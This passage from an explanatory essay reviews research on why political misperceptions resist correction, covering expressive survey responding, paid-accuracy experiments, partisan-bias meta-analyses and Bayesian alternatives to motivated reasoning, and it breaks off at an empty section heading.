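Most experiments give every participant the same paragraph or two of correction. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) instead asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why, and had a language model answer those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. In a 2025 follow-up experiment, the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. By comparison, PsyPost's *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies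 tend to work best* reports that a meta-analysis of attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs found an average effect of only 0.16. If the effect of the dialogues lasts because they address each person's own reasons, then some of the decay in other studies comes from how little those corrections said. The dialogues still reach only people who agree to take part.

### Motives in forgetting and in the choice of sources

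Neither Nyhan's explanation nor Coppock's finding of parallel updating rules out partisan motives. In the discussion of Coppock's book, the political scientist Jamie Druckman pointed out that Coppock did not measure people's motives, try to change them, or study how people look for information. Little added that motivated reasoning may be why the parties fail to converge.

Coppock also set aside messages about which groups support which positions. These messages often push the two parties in opposite directions, and several of the critics thought they make up most of political communication. The finding of parallel movement therefore describes how people respond to facts and arguments when party signals are weak. Sides observed that public opinion outside experiments has often not moved in parallel. This could happen even among fair-minded people if the two sides hear different information.

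Partisans may forget uncongenial arguments faster than congenial ones. When Coppock and his colleagues surveyed their online participants again ten days after the article on the flat tax, Republicans had kept 80% of the original effect and Democrats 58%. The remaining effects were about 0.9 points on the scale for Republicans and 0.3 for Democrats, so the effect on Republicans had gone from twice as large to three times as large. This could be because people are motivated to hold on to congenial arguments, or because Republicans heard more in favour of low taxes than Democrats did during those ten days. The percentages are also rough, since each is a ratio of two uncertain estimates. A better test would correct the same people on both congenial and uncongenial claims and compare how fast each correction faded.

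The small audience for fact-checks is similarly hard to interpret. Szewach and colleagues note that, in theories of motivated reasoning, people's preferences can affect which information they look for as well as how they judge it. Taber and Lodge's student participants chose arguments from sources they agreed with. But a reader who sincerely thinks fact-checkers are unreliable also has no reason to spend time on them, and some people never encounter the relevant fact-check. Some people who visited untrustworthy sites in 2016 also visited fact-checking sites, yet almost none of the people who read a given false article read the fact-check of it. Those visitors were not avoiding fact-checkers altogether, though some may have gone there to read about the other side's falsehoods.

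## Whether survey answers show what partisans believe

All three explanations rely on what people tell interviewers. Some partisans may give an answer that supports their party without believing it, which political scientists call expressive responding. Suppose a Republican accepts that troops found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq but tells a pollster that they did. A researcher who treated his answer as his posterior belief would wrongly conclude that he had resisted the correction. Until researchers know how common this is, they cannot say how far anyone departs from Bayes' rule.

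How much misreporting distorts the results depends partly on whether it stays constant. Suppose a reader's private belief falls from 80% to 57% after a correction. If he says 80% both times out of loyalty, he seems to have given the correction no weight. If he instead doubles his odds each time he answers an interviewer, he reports 89% and then 73%, and the change in his log odds is still right. A poll that asks only once doesn't measure change, so even a steady exaggeration makes a misperception look more common than it is.

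Misreporting might also be mistaken for backfire. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a 2019 review by John Bullock and Gabriel Lenz, describes Schaffner and Roche's study of how people responded when the government announced a large fall in unemployment a month before the 2012 election. Just after the announcement, Republicans became more likely to say that unemployment had risen. They may have searched their memories for bad economic news and believed what they found, but Bullock and Lenz think it more likely that these Republicans knew unemployment had fallen and would not say so.

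### Paying for correct answers

Researchers can pay survey participants for correct answers, so that anyone who gives a wrong answer to favour their party forgoes money. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, report two experiments on nationally representative samples of 618 Americans in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Participants answered five questions about economic facts, such as the unemployment rate and the size of the federal debt, under a time limit that made it hard to look anything up. Some earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004, or $2 in 2008. George W. Bush was president, so putting unemployment too low was a congenial error for a Republican and an uncongenial one for a Democrat.

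Without payment, 39.6% of partisans' answers were congenial errors and 28.1% were uncongenial errors, a gap of 11.5 points. Payment cut the gap to 6.1 points.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, measured the gap between the average Democrat's and the average Republican's answers as a percentage of the answer scale. Their questions covered the economy and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In a 2008 survey, each correct answer earned a lottery entry worth about 17 cents, and the gap fell from 12% to 5%. In 2012, people from an online labour market received between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer, and the gap fell from 15% to 6%. At $1 an answer, it shrank by 80%. Bullock and colleagues concluded that the gap in factual beliefs between the parties "may be more illusory than real".

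The gaps were modest to begin with, which seems to be normal for such questions. Bullock and Lenz cite a review of factual questions in the American National Election Studies from 1988 to 2008 that found an average gap of 15% between the parties. The gap over weapons in Iraq was much larger.

### Paying people to admit ignorance

Part of the gap between the parties comes from people who don't know the correct answer rather than from people concealing it. In their second experiment, Bullock and colleagues gave some participants a "don't know" option but no money for using it, and only 15% of answers were "don't know". When other participants could earn money for a correct answer and a smaller sum for "don't know", that share rose to 46%, and the gap between the parties was 80% smaller than among unpaid participants. At the highest rates, $1 for a correct answer and 33 cents for "don't know",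 the gap disappeared. At those rates, answering pays better on average only for people who think their chance of being right is greater than one in three.

Many of the answers in a partisan gap are therefore guesses, as some Democrats' answers about inflation under Ronald Reagan may have been. People who guess from party alone aren't lying, and they may be trying to get the answer right with the one clue they have. Many people in the PublicMind poll who said that troops had "probably" found weapons in Iraq might also have been guessing in this way.

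In Northwestern IPR's *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters’ Perception of the Facts?* (2019), Bullock advises pollsters to offer a "don't know" option and tell people that it is fine to use it. He says the partisan gap in answers collapses with "even the slightest encouragement". In his own experiment, however, far more people answered "don't know" when they were paid for it than when the option was merely available.

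### What payment changes

Paying people for correct answers can narrow the gap between partisans even if their unpaid answers were sincere. Suppose an interviewer asks a Republican whether unemployment fell while Obama was president. He may know that it fell but say that it rose, in which case a dollar might persuade him to answer honestly. Or he may not know, and guess that it rose because he thinks of a local factory that closed. Bullock and Lenz call this congenial inference, a term that also covers rules of thumb that favour one's own party. A dollar might make him think for longer and remember the shops that were hiring. In that case, his unpaid answer was sincere, to the extent that he had a belief at all.

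People might also give the answer they think a professor wants to hear. If they assumed that professors wanted liberal answers, payment should have narrowed the partisan gap most on questions whose correct answers favoured Democrats. In Bullock and colleagues' experiments, seven questions had correct answers that clearly favoured one party. On these, payment narrowed the gap by 12 points when the correct answer favoured Republicans and by 7 when it favoured Democrats.

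If payment mainly revealed hidden knowledge, people should also have got more answers right. In Prior and colleagues' first experiment, the share of correct answers rose by 5.7 percentage points, but in the second it rose by only 2.4, which could be due to chance. Another group in the second experiment received no money, only an on-screen appeal saying that it was "really important" to answer accurately.

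| Partisans' answers in 2008 | No payment or appeal | Appeal only | $2 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, favouring own party | 38.3% | 34.9% | 34.1% |
| Correct | 33.2% | 33.5% | 35.7% |
| Wrong, favouring the other party | 28.4% | 31.6% | 30.3% |

The appeal reduced the gap between the two kinds of error by about two thirds, slightly more than payment did, but it didn't make people more accurate. They made fewer errors that favoured their own party and more that favoured the other. They seem to have suspected that their guesses were biased and adjusted them, although each percentage has a margin of error of about three points. *Less Partisan but No More Competent* (Graham and Yair, 2025) found something similar when people were asked to tell facts from opinions. People tend to label opinions they agree with as facts. Letting them first say whether they agreed with a statement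 made their answers less partisan but no more accurate.

Other results fit misreporting better. In Prior and colleagues' second experiment, payment and the appeal had no effect on people who knew little about politics. The best-informed partisans had the largest gap among participants who received neither treatment, but this pattern disappeared among those who received either one. Well-informed people are the most likely to know an awkward fact and withhold it. Some of the evidence that political knowledge worsens bias may therefore reflect how people answer surveys.

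The clearest case of misreporting comes from Schaffner and Luks, who showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Obama's and Trump's inaugurations and asked which had more people in it. Obama's crowd was far larger, but 15% of Trump voters chose the picture of Trump's, compared with 2% of Clinton voters. Respondents could see the answer in the photographs, so they didn't need to remember it or guess. Bullock and Lenz accept that about 15% of Trump voters knowingly gave a wrong answer. They suspect that this is rare on other subjects, because people seldom know a political fact with that much confidence.

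### Rumours and live controversies

Few people care deeply about the exact unemployment rate, so these experiments may be weak evidence about more heated claims. When Prior and colleagues mentioned President Bush in the questions, payment and the appeal were about half as effective, though this difference could be due to chance.

Adam Berinsky studied the rumour that Obama is a Muslim by offering some people a survey five minutes shorter if they said he was not. Bullock and Lenz estimate that this offer was worth about $3 to them. Among Republicans, 42% of those who got the offer still said Obama was a Muslim, compared with 44% of those who did not.

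Berinsky also ran a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they believe without saying which ones. Half of them see an extra statement, in this case that Obama is a Muslim, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who believe it. The estimate was 37% of Republicans, so perhaps seven percentage points of the 44% were expressive answers. This method can miss misreporting, because people who admit an embarrassing belief only when anonymous cancel out those who stop pretending to hold it.

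Claims of fraud in the 2020 election also appear mostly sincere. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, tested this with appeals for honesty, a list experiment, chances to express related feelings, and bets on believers' predictions about coming events. They found that nearly everyone who endorsed the claim seemed to believe it, though only about half of them were confident.

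Payment has had mixed effects on answers about other controversies. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior* (Peterson and Iyengar, 2021), people could look for information before they answered questions on subjects such as climate change, immigrant crime and voter fraud. According to a later summary in *When Talk Isn’t Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026), payment reduced the gap between the parties by about a third.

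A follow-up on COVID-19, *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, found that paying for correct answers had less effect. In July 2020, 1,447 partisans each chose a news report to read before every question, on matters such as whether official figures exaggerated deaths from the virus. The average gap in accuracy between the parties was 29 percentage points. Paying 25 cents for each correct answer raised accuracy by one point, which could be chance, and paying $1 raised it by three. On other divisive subjects in the same survey, the 25-cent payment raised accuracy by five points and the $1 payment by four.

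These small effects are fairly good evidence of sincerity. People who know which answer the researchers consider correct can give it for the money without believing it, so payment should exaggerate how much people misreport. The payments also left people's choice of news almost unchanged. Republicans were 34 points more likely than Democrats to choose a right-leaning outlet for news about the virus, and if they had privately doubted those outlets, the chance to earn money should have led some of them to choose others. It seems unlikely that a dollar was simply too little to outweigh the pleasure of backing one's side in a heated dispute, because Bullock and colleagues' participants responded to 17 cents, and quadrupling the payment in the COVID-19 study made little difference.

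### Beliefs that cost money

Partisans sometimes act on their stated views at their own expense. Bullock and Lenz cite a study by Wintoki and Xi, which found that mutual-fund managers invested disproportionately in companies run by people from their own party. This shifted about 7% of assets, lowered the funds' average returns and made them more volatile, so the managers were evidently not acting on superior information. But they may simply have liked these executives, which would not require any false belief.

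Health care decisions suggest that partisans believe at least some of what they tell surveys. Republicans enrolled in insurance under Obama's health reform at lower rates than Democrats, and parents seem to vaccinate their children more when their own party holds the presidency. Household spending is weaker evidence of sincerity. Gerber and Huber reported in 2009 that consumption rose after elections in places that had backed the winner, but Mary McGrath later traced this result largely to unusual data from one state in one year.

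### Forecasts before and after Trump's return

After the 2024 election, Democrats became much more pessimistic about the economy and Republicans much more optimistic. To test whether people believed what they said, two research teams paid respondents for accurate forecasts, since nobody could look up the answers.

Matthew Graham asked over 2,800 American adults in April and May 2025 to predict upcoming official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Republicans were more positive than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without payment and by 0.38 when a correct forecast earned $2. This reduction could be due to chance. Paid participants spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, so the money made them try harder, but Republicans and Democrats were still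 about as far apart.

Rholes and Wabitsch reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked about 1,000 people in September 2024, and about as many in March 2025, to forecast inflation over the next year. Some were offered up to $10 for accuracy, payable a year later, while others received a fixed sum. Among those paid a fixed sum, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.7% to 11.6% between the two surveys, while Republicans' fell from 6.0% to −2.1%. Paying for accuracy shrank the gap between the parties by about 70%.

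Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the gap to "cheap talk", the economists' term for statements that have no consequences for the speaker. But Republicans on average forecast falling prices, which also suggests careless answers, and payment discourages carelessness as well as insincerity. Rholes and Wabitsch offered a larger prize than Graham did and asked about a more distant figure, about which people probably had less information. Graham also found that answers about inflation were less stable than other answers.

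Their experiment also shows how misreporting can distort a measure of learning. Everyone saw the same forecasts from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and then gave a second answer. Democrats and Republicans who weren't paid seemed to learn from the forecasts differently. Payment removed most of that difference, because paid Democrats changed their answers less. Presumably the unpaid Democrats had exaggerated their first answers and so had more to correct. Misreporting can therefore make people look more responsive to information than they are, as well as less.

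### How much apparent resistance this removes

Across 44 American studies, methods for reducing expressive responding shrink the average gap between the parties by about a quarter, from 19% of the scale to 14%. Paying respondents shrinks it by about a third. Results vary widely, and Graham told Dolan that about 40% of published estimates show no clear effect. *Economic Evaluations and Partisan Faultfinding*, which uses daily Gallup surveys, finds that answers about the national economy are more politicised than answers about personal finances.

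Some of the survey evidence, including part of the disagreement about inflation that impressed Bartels, does not support the motivational explanation. People who give an answer to support their party have a partisan motive, but it affects what they say in an interview, not how they read a correction. Prior and colleagues therefore distinguish "motivated responding" from motivated processing of information. Rumours and controversies on which people seem to mean what they say can still count as evidence for the explanation. But sincerity does not show that a motive produced the belief, since someone who trusts the wrong sources can be just as sincere.

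The "don't know" results support the Bayesian explanation, because they show that partisan gaps can arise among people who are guessing. But a Bayesian who is guessing has a weak prior and should readily accept a correction from a trusted source. Guessing therefore explains wrong answers in polls better than it explains resistance to correction.

The third explanation is the least affected. Bullock and Lenz note that a correction should have little effect on people who already know the truth and give a false answer only to support their party, so the success of most corrections suggests that the false answers were largely sincere. Many Republicans, for example, changed their answers when Obama released his birth certificate. Some of the later return to false answers might still have been a show of party support, because partisans had more reason to show it in an election year.

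Prior and colleagues call their results "good news for democracy", since partisans who hide the truth from interviewers can still use it when they vote. *Expressive Survey Responding*, by Malka and Adelman, re-examines the evidence behind this optimism. An experiment by Robbett and Matthews gives one reason for doubt. Groups won money if they voted for the correct answer to a factual question, and the gap between the parties' answers shrank by about 60% when a participant's own vote decided the outcome. A single vote almost never decides a national election, so voters may have as little reason to be accurate in the polling booth as in an unpaid survey.

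## Why a neutral comparison is hard to build when people judge the strength of information differently

If every partisan answered surveys honestly, a researcher could measure how far a correction changed each person's beliefs, but not how far it should have changed them. To show bias, she has to compare reactions to congenial and uncongenial information of equal strength. But the strength of an argument, a study or a witness's testimony depends on what the reader already believes about the subject and the source. Two items that match word for word may therefore differ in strength for everyone who reads them.

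### How an opinion of the source can excuse almost any response

The biased reader in the earlier example started at 80%. A correction lowered him only to 70%, while a supporting message of equal strength raised him to 92%, so he seemed to give uncongenial information half weight. But this assumes that he considers the two messages equally strong. Turning Bayes' rule round gives the likelihood ratio that would justify any change of belief:

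likelihood ratio = posterior odds / prior odds

His odds fell from 4 to 2.3 after the correction and rose from 4 to 12 after the supporting message, so Bayesian updating would require likelihood ratios of 0.58 and 3. Suppose both messages come from one fact-checker, who either confirms or denies every claim she examines. If he thinks she confirms 52% of true claims and 17% of false ones, her confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 52/17, or about 3, and her denial has one of 48/83, or about 0.58. On this reading he is not biased. He gives her confirmations more weight than her denials because he thinks she often denies true claims but seldom confirms false ones.

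A theorist can explain almost any pair of reactions to a source's two possible verdicts by assuming the reader has a suitable opinion of the source. The exception is a reader who grows more confident in a claim whichever verdict the source gives, because the two verdicts cannot both be more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Most experiments show each person only one verdict from a given source, so they would seldom reveal even that mistake. Motivated and Bayesian readers would therefore produce the same data, a problem called observational equivalence.

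### The same study with its result reversed

Experimenters have tried to avoid this problem by keeping the information the same and changing only which side it favours. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes two standard designs. In "outcome switching", people read about the same methods, but some see a welcome result and others an unwelcome one, as in the 1979 death penalty experiment. In "party cues", people read the same information, endorsed by one party or the other.

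Both designs rely on the principle, from rational choice theory, that a trivial change in presentation should not change a judgement. People break it when, for example, describing the same outcomes as lives lost instead of lives saved changes their choice. By this principle, anyone who thinks better of a study when its result is reversed is biased.

A study's result is relevant to judging its quality. Since at least 1993, when Jonathan Koehler published an article on how prior beliefs influence scientists' judgements of evidence, critics have argued that readers can reasonably use what they already know to judge how good a piece of evidence is. For example, a physicist who reads a careful report of a perpetual motion machine will suspect a mistake, even if she can't find it.

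Suppose that half of all studies of the death penalty are sound and always reach the right answer, while the other half have hidden flaws and reach either answer at random. Readers can't tell from a study's description which kind it is. A supporter of the penalty who is 80% confident that it deters murder expects 80% of sound studies to find deterrence, but only 50% of flawed ones. For this supporter, the chance that a study is sound is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 62%, if it finds deterrence, and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 29%, if a study with the same method finds none. For an opponent who is only 20% confident that the penalty deters murder, the chance is 29% if the study finds deterrence and 62% if it doesn't.

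| | Supporter (starts at 80%) | Opponent (starts at 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the study is sound, if it finds deterrence | 62% | 29% |
| Chance that the study is sound, if it finds none | 29% | 62% |
| Belief in deterrence after a study that finds it | 92% | 43% |
| Belief in deterrence after a study that finds none | 57% | 8% |

Each reader thinks the study that supports their existing view is about twice as likely to be sound, even though neither wants a particular answer. Yet both give the evidence the same weight, because a finding of deterrence turns up in 75% of studies if the penalty deters and in 25% if it doesn't. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 3 for both the supporter and the opponent, and their beliefs move the same distance in log odds, in the direction of the evidence. Guess and Coppock found much the same pattern when they repeated the 1979 experiment.

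It is reasonable to judge a study's quality by its result only when the description leaves the reader in doubt about that quality. If readers could check every step from the page, they would learn nothing more about the quality of the work from the result. Someone who calls a sample of 200 too small when they dislike the finding, and large enough when they like it, is applying two standards to a sample size they can see.

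The distance between a finding and the reader's own estimate may also matter. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) point out that discarding information far from one's prior may be perfectly rational, because such information seems implausible. A person who thinks unemployment is 5% may accept a report of 6% but assume that a report of 40% is a misprint. By the same reasoning, an accurate correction could have the least effect on the people who are furthest from the truth.

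Tappin and colleagues put the objection in terms of cause and effect. Because experimenters assign the results at random, they can be sure that reversing a result changes people's ratings. But they can attribute the change to a motive only if the reversal affects ratings through that motive alone, a condition statisticians call excludability. Reversing a result also changes whether the study fits what the reader believes, so those beliefs could explain some or all of the change.

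Some of the errors in these experiments are real but may not come from wishes. Kahan and others found that people who could interpret numbers about a skin cream did worse when the same numbers challenged their views on gun control. A reader's opinion of the source cannot justify misreading a table. But the philosopher Daniel Williams notes in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (2023) that people also judge arguments by their conclusions when nothing is at stake. They are more likely to call an argument valid if it ends with "Roses are living things" than if it ends with "Mice are insects". Psychologists call this belief bias, a reasoning error that occurs without any motive.

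### The same plan from a different party

Geoffrey Cohen published the best-known experiment with party labels in 2003. He showed Democrats and Republicans the same welfare plans and told them that either most Democrats or most Republicans in Congress strongly supported a plan. Both groups liked a plan better when their own party was said to support it, and some people endorsed plans they would otherwise have opposed.

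A short summary of a plan leaves out a great deal, so a party's support is evidence about the rest. Suppose a Democrat reads a summary and thinks she would be equally likely to approve or disapprove of the plan if she knew everything about it. She believes her party backs 80% of the plans she would approve of and 40% of those she wouldn't, while Republicans back 40% and 80%. Her party's support should raise the probability that she would approve to 67%, and Republican support should lower it to 33%. She therefore has good reason to expect different things of the plan depending on which party supports it, even though the summary is the same.

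This account is less convincing when people have read the details of a policy and the party label still influences them more. It then works only if they trust their party's judgement much more than their own, which may not be absurd for a subject like welfare policy that few people study.

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, list three processes that would give the same result. People may infer from the label what the policy contains (inference), change their opinion to protect their identity as party members (motivated reasoning), or keep their opinion but give an answer that supports the party (expressive responding). A researcher who sees only the final ratings cannot tell which process produced them.

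### Fifty-one experiments on partisan bias

These objections apply to the largest body of evidence for partisan bias. The meta-analysis by Ditto et al. combined 51 experiments, with 18,815 participants in total, that each used one of the two designs. It measured bias as the correlation, *r*, between how congenial the information was and how favourably people judged it. The average was 0.245, which corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation between ratings of congenial and uncongenial information. The correlation was similar for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255), and for experiments that varied the content (0.236) and the source (0.251).

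The two experiments usually used to illustrate these designs are not typical, because they found the two largest effects in the whole set. Cohen's had 79 participants and found a correlation of 0.70, and the 1979 death penalty experiment had 48 participants and found a correlation of 0.64. Unpublished studies averaged 0.14, about half the average for published ones. Ditto et al. also estimate that the true effect varies from almost nothing in some settings to nearly 0.5 in others.

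Ditto et al. tried to weaken the Bayesian objection by leaving out experiments, such as Taber and Lodge's, that compared loosely matched essays, and experiments that measured only people's general opinion afterwards. They included only studies that asked people to judge the information itself, for example the quality of a method or the acceptability of an action. Even so, they conceded that explanations based on prior beliefs are "notoriously difficult to rule out completely".

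Jonathan Baron and John Jost thought this concession far too small. They argued in 2019 that such results show beliefs affecting other beliefs, and that desires aren't needed to explain them. Ditto and his co-authors replied in *Partisan bias and its discontents* that Bayes' rule requires a reader's prior to affect what he believes after seeing a study, but does not require him to judge the study's validity by whether he agrees with it. Someone who judged validity only that way could never learn that he was wrong. The supporter and the opponent in the table don't have this serious fault, because they still learn from studies they disagree with, even though they rate them as probably flawed.

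The reply also compares these experiments with research on prejudice, in which people mark an identical essay lower when they think a woman wrote it. A marker could defend himself by citing a prior belief that women write worse, but few people would accept that defence. This is the best argument in the reply, because it shows that a judgement can be consistent with one's priors and still be unfair. But it supports a charge of bias rather than motivated reasoning, because the marker may believe that women write worse without wanting it to be true.

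Ordinary people seem to share Ditto and his co-authors' standard for what counts as bias. The reply reports a survey of 401 online workers, each of whom read about one of four experimental results. For each result, more than 90% of those who read about it called it evidence of bias, and the figure was 98% for the result on rating scientific methods. But most of those workers had presumably never considered whether a surprising result might be a sign of a flawed study.

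The reply gives three examples of judgements that it considers hard to defend as rational. People judge the same mark on a ballot paper to be a valid vote for their own candidate but an invalid one for the opponent. They judge the same dirty trick in a campaign to be worse when the other party plays it. And they are readier to see intimidation in a film of a protest when they oppose the cause. Prior beliefs do seem a strained explanation for the ballot judgements, but in the meta-analysis that experiment has a correlation of only 0.04 among 100 participants, which could easily be chance. The correlations for the dirty trick and the protest are larger, at 0.19 and 0.37, and it is easier to imagine an honest reason for those judgements. For instance, a partisan might assume that his own side had been provoked.

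In their reply, Ditto and colleagues accept that in experiments like Cohen's, relying on a trusted party may be a reasonable way to judge an unfamiliar policy. They also cite earlier experiments, including some of Ditto's own, in which researchers gave the groups equal prior beliefs, or traced harsh judgements to emotion, and still found motivated reasoning. A meta-analyst cannot add such controls to completed studies. In a later review, *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment*, Ditto, Celniker and colleagues (2024) still describe favouritism towards one's own side as robust, and extend the description to what partisans seek out, believe and remember. It is hard to dispute that partisans favour their own side in these ways, but the experiments in the meta-analysis do not establish whether they do so because they want to.

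### Why a climate sceptic rejects a scientific report

Druckman and McGrath apply the same criticism to research on climate change. They imagine a sceptic who reads a scientific report on human-caused warming and a news article about the "great climate hoax", then dismisses the report and accepts the article. He may be protecting his belief, or he may want the truth but distrust scientists and trust the news outlet. Either motive would lead him to the same opinion. To attribute that opinion to a directional motive, a researcher has to show that he had one and that he judged the evidence so as to satisfy it. Druckman and McGrath found very little research on climate change that showed both.

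In one experiment, researchers told people that scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. This increased belief among Democrats and among Republicans who knew little, but not among Republicans who knew a lot. The well-informed Republicans may have used their knowledge to defend their existing views, or they may have trusted climate scientists less to begin with. In another experiment, Republicans read one of eight messages in favour of government action on the climate. None of the messages increased their support, and three reduced it. Even people who were trying to be accurate could react this way, because it can be sensible to do the opposite of what a speaker recommends if you think the speaker is well informed, has opposite interests and is really addressing someone else. This explanation fits messages from a Democrat better than messages from a Republican, and the experiment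 used both.

Openness to information does not guarantee true beliefs, either. After watching a video alleging a climate conspiracy, both liberals and conservatives became less likely to think that scientists agree about climate change. People also believe in climate change more on unusually warm days, whatever their party. In both cases they learn without partisan bias, but from evidence that a scientist would consider worthless.

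Druckman and McGrath say that motivated reasoning is hard to identify, not that it is rare. But they also hold that people who want to be accurate will not let their belief about warming affect their judgment of the quality of a report on it. That seems too strict, since the readers in the death penalty example similarly let their beliefs affect their judgment, and had good reason to.

The distinction matters to anyone who writes corrections. A reader who wants the truth but distrusts scientists might listen to someone he does trust, such as a religious leader. A reader who is protecting a belief would find fault with that person too, and no source could persuade him until his motive changed.

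### A motive that acts only on prior beliefs

What people want to be true may also shape their beliefs before a correction arrives. The main difficulty, as summarised in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025), is that someone who is confident of a claim because he wants it to be true responds to new information in much the same way as someone who is confident because he has seen real evidence. *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning From Bayesian Updating* (Andrew Little, 2025) treats the problem formally.

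The reason is clear from Bayes' rule in logarithms. Let *E* be the log odds that a person's past evidence supports, *M* the amount that his wishes add, and *L* the log likelihood ratio of the new information. Then

belief before = *E* + *M*

belief after = *E* + *M* + *L*

The change is *L*, which does not depend on the motive. Suppose one reader has seen good evidence for a false claim and is 80% sure of it. Another has seen evidence that supports only 50%, but wishful thinking has raised his belief to 80% as well. The correction in the earlier example, with its likelihood ratio of 1/3, takes both of them to 57%. Someone who measured their beliefs before and after would conclude that both had followed Bayes' rule, even though the second reader should be at 25% given the evidence he has seen.

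If a motive has shaped a person's prior belief, a researcher could detect it only by knowing what evidence that person had met over the years and how strong it was, which is close to impossible outside a laboratory. If the motive instead affects *L*, the strength the person assigns to new information, it changes how far their belief moves, but only someone who knew the correct value of *L* could tell.

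The psychologist Keith Stanovich has suggested that motivated reasoning produces the priors people bring to these experiments. Williams answers that this may be so, but that the experiments cannot show it because they provide no evidence of where the priors came from. Stanovich's suggestion would still reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Corrections could work about as well for partisans as for anyone else, and partisans could remain badly wrong because they started further from the truth than their evidence warranted.

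### Williams's defence of partisan bias

Williams accepts nearly all of these criticisms but still thinks partisans engage in motivated reasoning. He argues that the critics have shown only that another theory can be made to fit the data. An inventive enough theorist can always do that, so scientists also ask which theory is simpler, explains more and agrees better with what they know from other fields.

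Williams proposes that people treat their party as a coalition whose interests they share, and become its unpaid press secretaries without realising it. A press secretary has to defend a conclusion that somebody else has chosen, but she also has to be believed, so she selects and interprets facts and rarely invents them. His main support comes from experiments in which people who had to argue for a randomly assigned position came to believe it more.

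The theory explains some things that differences in trust and information explain less easily. Partisans' errors about the economy or crime tend to flatter their own party, whereas ignorance alone might produce errors in any direction. Partisans also exaggerate dangers that their party promises to fight, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people believe whatever is pleasant. Similar favouritism appears among sports fans and in ethnic and international conflicts. Williams also asks why partisans would rely on such obviously slanted media if they wanted only the truth.

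A critic could answer that partisans may not notice the slant, because a source that agrees with them on matters they are sure of seems reliable. If that source is biased towards their party, this would also explain why their errors favour that party. Williams replies that people interpret events in their party's favour even when no journalist or politician has told them how to. But his evidence for this includes the experiments with ballot papers, dirty tricks and the film of a protest, and he had earlier granted that prior beliefs could explain the result with the film. He also admits that his theory is hard to reconcile with findings that partisans avoid the other side's arguments, since a good press secretary would want to know what her opponents were saying.

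Williams's theory is also limited as an explanation of political misperceptions. It predicts that people will accept clear evidence and then reinterpret it, as partisans did with the number of American deaths in Iraq. Williams says that partisans could be extremely biased even if they held few demonstrably false beliefs. His theory therefore does little to explain why people still believed that troops had found weapons in Iraq 12 years after the claim was refuted.

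### Asking people how strong they find the evidence

A more direct approach is to ask each person for the missing likelihoods. Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado, in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction* (2025), did this with 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans. Participants read a story about Henry Light, an invented politician running for re-election. Different versions of the story called him a Democrat, called him a Republican or named no party. A prosecutor accused him of taking a bribe, and later a second prosecutor said the bribery had not happened.

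Participants rated how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that Light had taken the bribe at the start, after the accusation and after the correction. They also rated how reliable the prosecutor was. Then they imagined four situations, in which Light had or had not taken the bribe and the prosecutor was or was not reliable, and said how likely the prosecutor would be to report bribery in each. Sanna and colleagues used these answers to build a separate Bayesian model for each participant and calculate what that person should have believed at each stage, given their own assumptions.

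The accusation raised belief in the bribe by about eight points, whether Light belonged to the participant's party, the other party or neither. After the correction, average belief in all three groups returned to within about three points of where it started, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Participants were more suspicious of a politician from the other party from the start, but his party had no detectable effect on how their beliefs changed.

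Participants updated their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian but cautious way. After the accusation, they believed in the bribe less than their own answers implied they should. After the correction, their beliefs did not differ significantly from the predictions. The correlation between actual and predicted beliefs was 0.51, so the models predicted individuals' beliefs only moderately well.

These results count against a large partisan bias, but not against a small one. Only 66 participants read about a politician from their own party, and 62 read about one from the other party. Because the shift was only eight points, even a sizeable difference between the two groups would have been hard to detect. The return to the starting point is also less informative than it looks, because a cautious reader who gives half weight to everything would return there too. Participants also didn't have to give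 up a long-held belief. They had learned of the accusation only minutes earlier, it concerned a fictional politician, and both messages came from prosecutors, whom they generally considered reliable.

Party did affect what people thought of the accuser. They rated him 18 points less reliable than prosecutors in general when he accused a politician from their own party, but only 10 points less reliable when he accused one from the other party. The gap was also 18 points when the story named no party, so participants seem to have been lenient towards a man who accused an opponent and no harsher than usual towards one who accused an ally. This makes it less likely that they were trying to discredit an unwelcome source. Sanna and colleagues add that people thought a bribe less likely when the politician was from their own party, so the accusation was more surprising and gave them a fair reason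 to doubt the accuser.

Asking people for their own likelihoods cannot establish that they judged them honestly. Suppose a Democrat would normally say that a prosecutor is four times as likely to allege bribery if a politician is guilty as if he is innocent. After reading that the accused man is a Democrat, he says one and a half times instead, and then changes his belief by exactly the amount that ratio implies. A model built from his answers would predict his belief perfectly, and he would look like a good Bayesian. Yet letting party loyalty change the likelihoods is what Kahan means by politically motivated reasoning. Sanna and colleagues themselves warn that internal consistency is not the same as rationality.

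Researchers could ask people about prosecutors before and after revealing the politician's party. If the answers changed, motivated reasoning might be the reason. But people might also sincerely believe that prosecutors pursue one party more eagerly than the other, and that belief would become relevant only once they knew the politician's party.

### Ways round the problem

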